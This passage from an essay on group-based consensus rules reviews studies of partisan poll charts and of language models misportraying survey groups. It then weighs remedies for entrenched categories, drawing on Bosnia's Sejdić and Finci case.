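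Holder and Bearfield (2023), in *Polarizing Political Polls*, tested this second possibility with charts of Democratic and Republican opinion. In their main experiment, 1,212 Americans gave their views on five relatively unfamiliar policies, such as importing prescription drugs from Canada. Some first saw invented figures for each party's support. When the chart showed their own party opposing a policy, they rated it 4.9 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw a neutral picture. A sentence stating which party was for the policy and which was against it lowered support by almost as much, 4.7 points. A chart showing overall national opposition lowered support by 3.2 points.

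Charts showing the party in favour had less effect, probably because some of the policies were already popular. Holder and Bearfield conclude that showing partisan divisions can push the parties further apart. Charts emphasising common ground neither reduced polarisation nor made it worse.

These effects are fairly small, and the experiments used invented or exaggerated figures and measured opinions right after people saw the charts. If people see accurate figures and all move the same fraction of the way towards their own group's average, that average stays the same but the spread within each group shrinks. Suppose two equal groups average 60 and 40 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points in each. Group membership then accounts for 14% of the variation in opinion. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards their group's average, it accounts for 20%, and the groups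 would be easier for an algorithm to separate.

Conformity can also moderate people's views. In an earlier experiment on gun policy, Holder and Bearfield found that very conservative participants became more favourable to liberal policies after seeing that some Republicans supported them.

Party membership is often a long-standing identity, so a cluster that someone has just joined should influence them less than a party does. It may still have some influence, because earlier studies reviewed by Holder and Bearfield found that even people who share our birthday can have an outsized influence on us. An organiser can easily reduce the risk by showing the map only after people have finished voting. Experiments that randomly show or hide the map would help measure the risk.

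### When a model answers for a group

Language models could also entrench categories if organisers use them to answer for a group's members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in 100 responses. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve this, because its text became incoherent before its opinions became as varied as people's.

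The models also often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members, particularly for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration and told to answer as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

Those models date from 2023, but more recent ones have a related problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated samples understated variation or turned groups into caricatures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and compared the answers. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks,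 the figures were 1.5% for real Americans and up to 67% for the models, and larger models were no better.

Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, which they define as losing the differences between groups. But it fits well with the loss of differences within groups that Wang and colleagues found. In the two-group example, cutting the standard deviation within each group from 25 points to 10 would raise the share of variance explained by group membership from 14% to 50%, even if both averages were right. The models often got the averages wrong too, exaggerating the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

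An organiser who relied on such answers would tend to conclude that the chosen categories mattered a lot, and keep using them. The group rule might also protect the wrong group. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find the group with the most extreme view on a question, they picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases.

The distortion was smaller for the median question, where the models overstated the share explained by a demographic trait by about 3 to 14 percentage points, excluding one run in which most answers were invalid. These results apply only to models given a demographic profile. DeepMind's systems and the projects using Remesh relied on participants' own opinions or votes, so they had information about how members of a group differ.

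### What dropping the categories would hide

Removing categories from the data doesn't remove the disadvantages associated with them. An organiser who never asks about disability, for instance, may not notice that wheelchair users object to a statement. This illustrates Young's argument that comparing only individuals can hide structural injustice. The European Court of Human Rights similarly said in the Bosnian case that states may treat groups differently to correct inequalities between them, and that failing to do so can sometimes itself be discrimination.

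Juon's 2025 results also suggest that reducing inequality makes group identities less important. If so, organisers who use a category to find and correct a disadvantage could eventually need that category less.

But recording a category doesn't require giving it a near-veto. An organiser can choose a statement with a rule that doesn't use groups, then check approval by disability, income or ethnicity and investigate any low figures. This keeps the information and reduces the reward for organising around the categories, but it protects groups less than the group rule does, because the organiser can ignore a low figure. Committing to redraft the statement if any group's approval falls below a set level would restore some of that protection, along with some of the incentive to be on the list.

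### Possible remedies

Redrawing the groups each round deals most directly with outdated categories, but scores from different rounds are then no longer comparable. Organisers should therefore track long-term disadvantage separately, with questions that stay the same. They could also choose the division that favours the statement they want, so they should fix the method for drawing groups before seeing the votes.

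**Self-chosen membership** sounds closer to Lijphart's preferred approach, but participants also have to be able to choose which groups are on the list. Bosnians chose their own ethnic affiliation, with no test of language or religion, but the constitution gave full political rights only to those who chose one of three labels. An open list would let any sufficiently large set of participants register as a group. It would also invite manipulation. If a group of ten rates a statement 0.20 on average and ten supporters who rate it 0.90 join, the group's average rises to 0.55. Closing registration before people see the candidate statements would make this harder, though not impossible.

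**Using several partitions at once** lets the same person count as a woman, a Republican and a young adult, so no single label determines all of her influence. But taking the minimum over all the partitions gives even more groups a near-veto. If a statement's lowest group average is 0.72 by age, 0.66 by religion and 0.30 by party, its score is 0.30. Averaging the three minimums gives 0.56, which reduces each category's power but could let through a statement that one party strongly dislikes. Averaging over splits defined by the statements themselves involves the same compromise. The list of partitions can also become as fixed as a list of groups.

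An organiser should at least provide an "others" group, with the same standing as the rest, for people who fit none of the named groups. This would prevent the complete exclusion that Sejdić and Finci faced, but the group's average could still hide the objections of a few Roma participants, just as the second cluster's average hid M's. A rule that protects every sizeable coalition would help those participants only if there were enough of them to form one.

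The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, suggested another approach for Bosnia's presidency. Parliament could vote on slates of three candidates, with no two from the same constituent people or from the "others". This rule prevents one group from taking every place, but it doesn't reserve places for particular groups. An organiser could similarly require a statement to do well in several groups without specifying which, although the same small group might then lose every time.

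Expiry dates would make organisers justify keeping a category, because its near-veto would end automatically unless participants voted to renew it. A general hope of change isn't enough, as Bosnia shows. According to the judgment, the international mediators knew that the ethnic restrictions probably conflicted with human rights, and they gave the European Convention on Human Rights priority over other law partly so that the restrictions could be phased out. Fourteen years later, the restrictions were still in force. Before a renewal vote, the organiser could give participants recent evidence on whether the groups still disagree and whether their circumstances still differ. Everyone, including the unclassified, should take part in the vote. It should not use the group rule, because the listed groups could then block their own removal.
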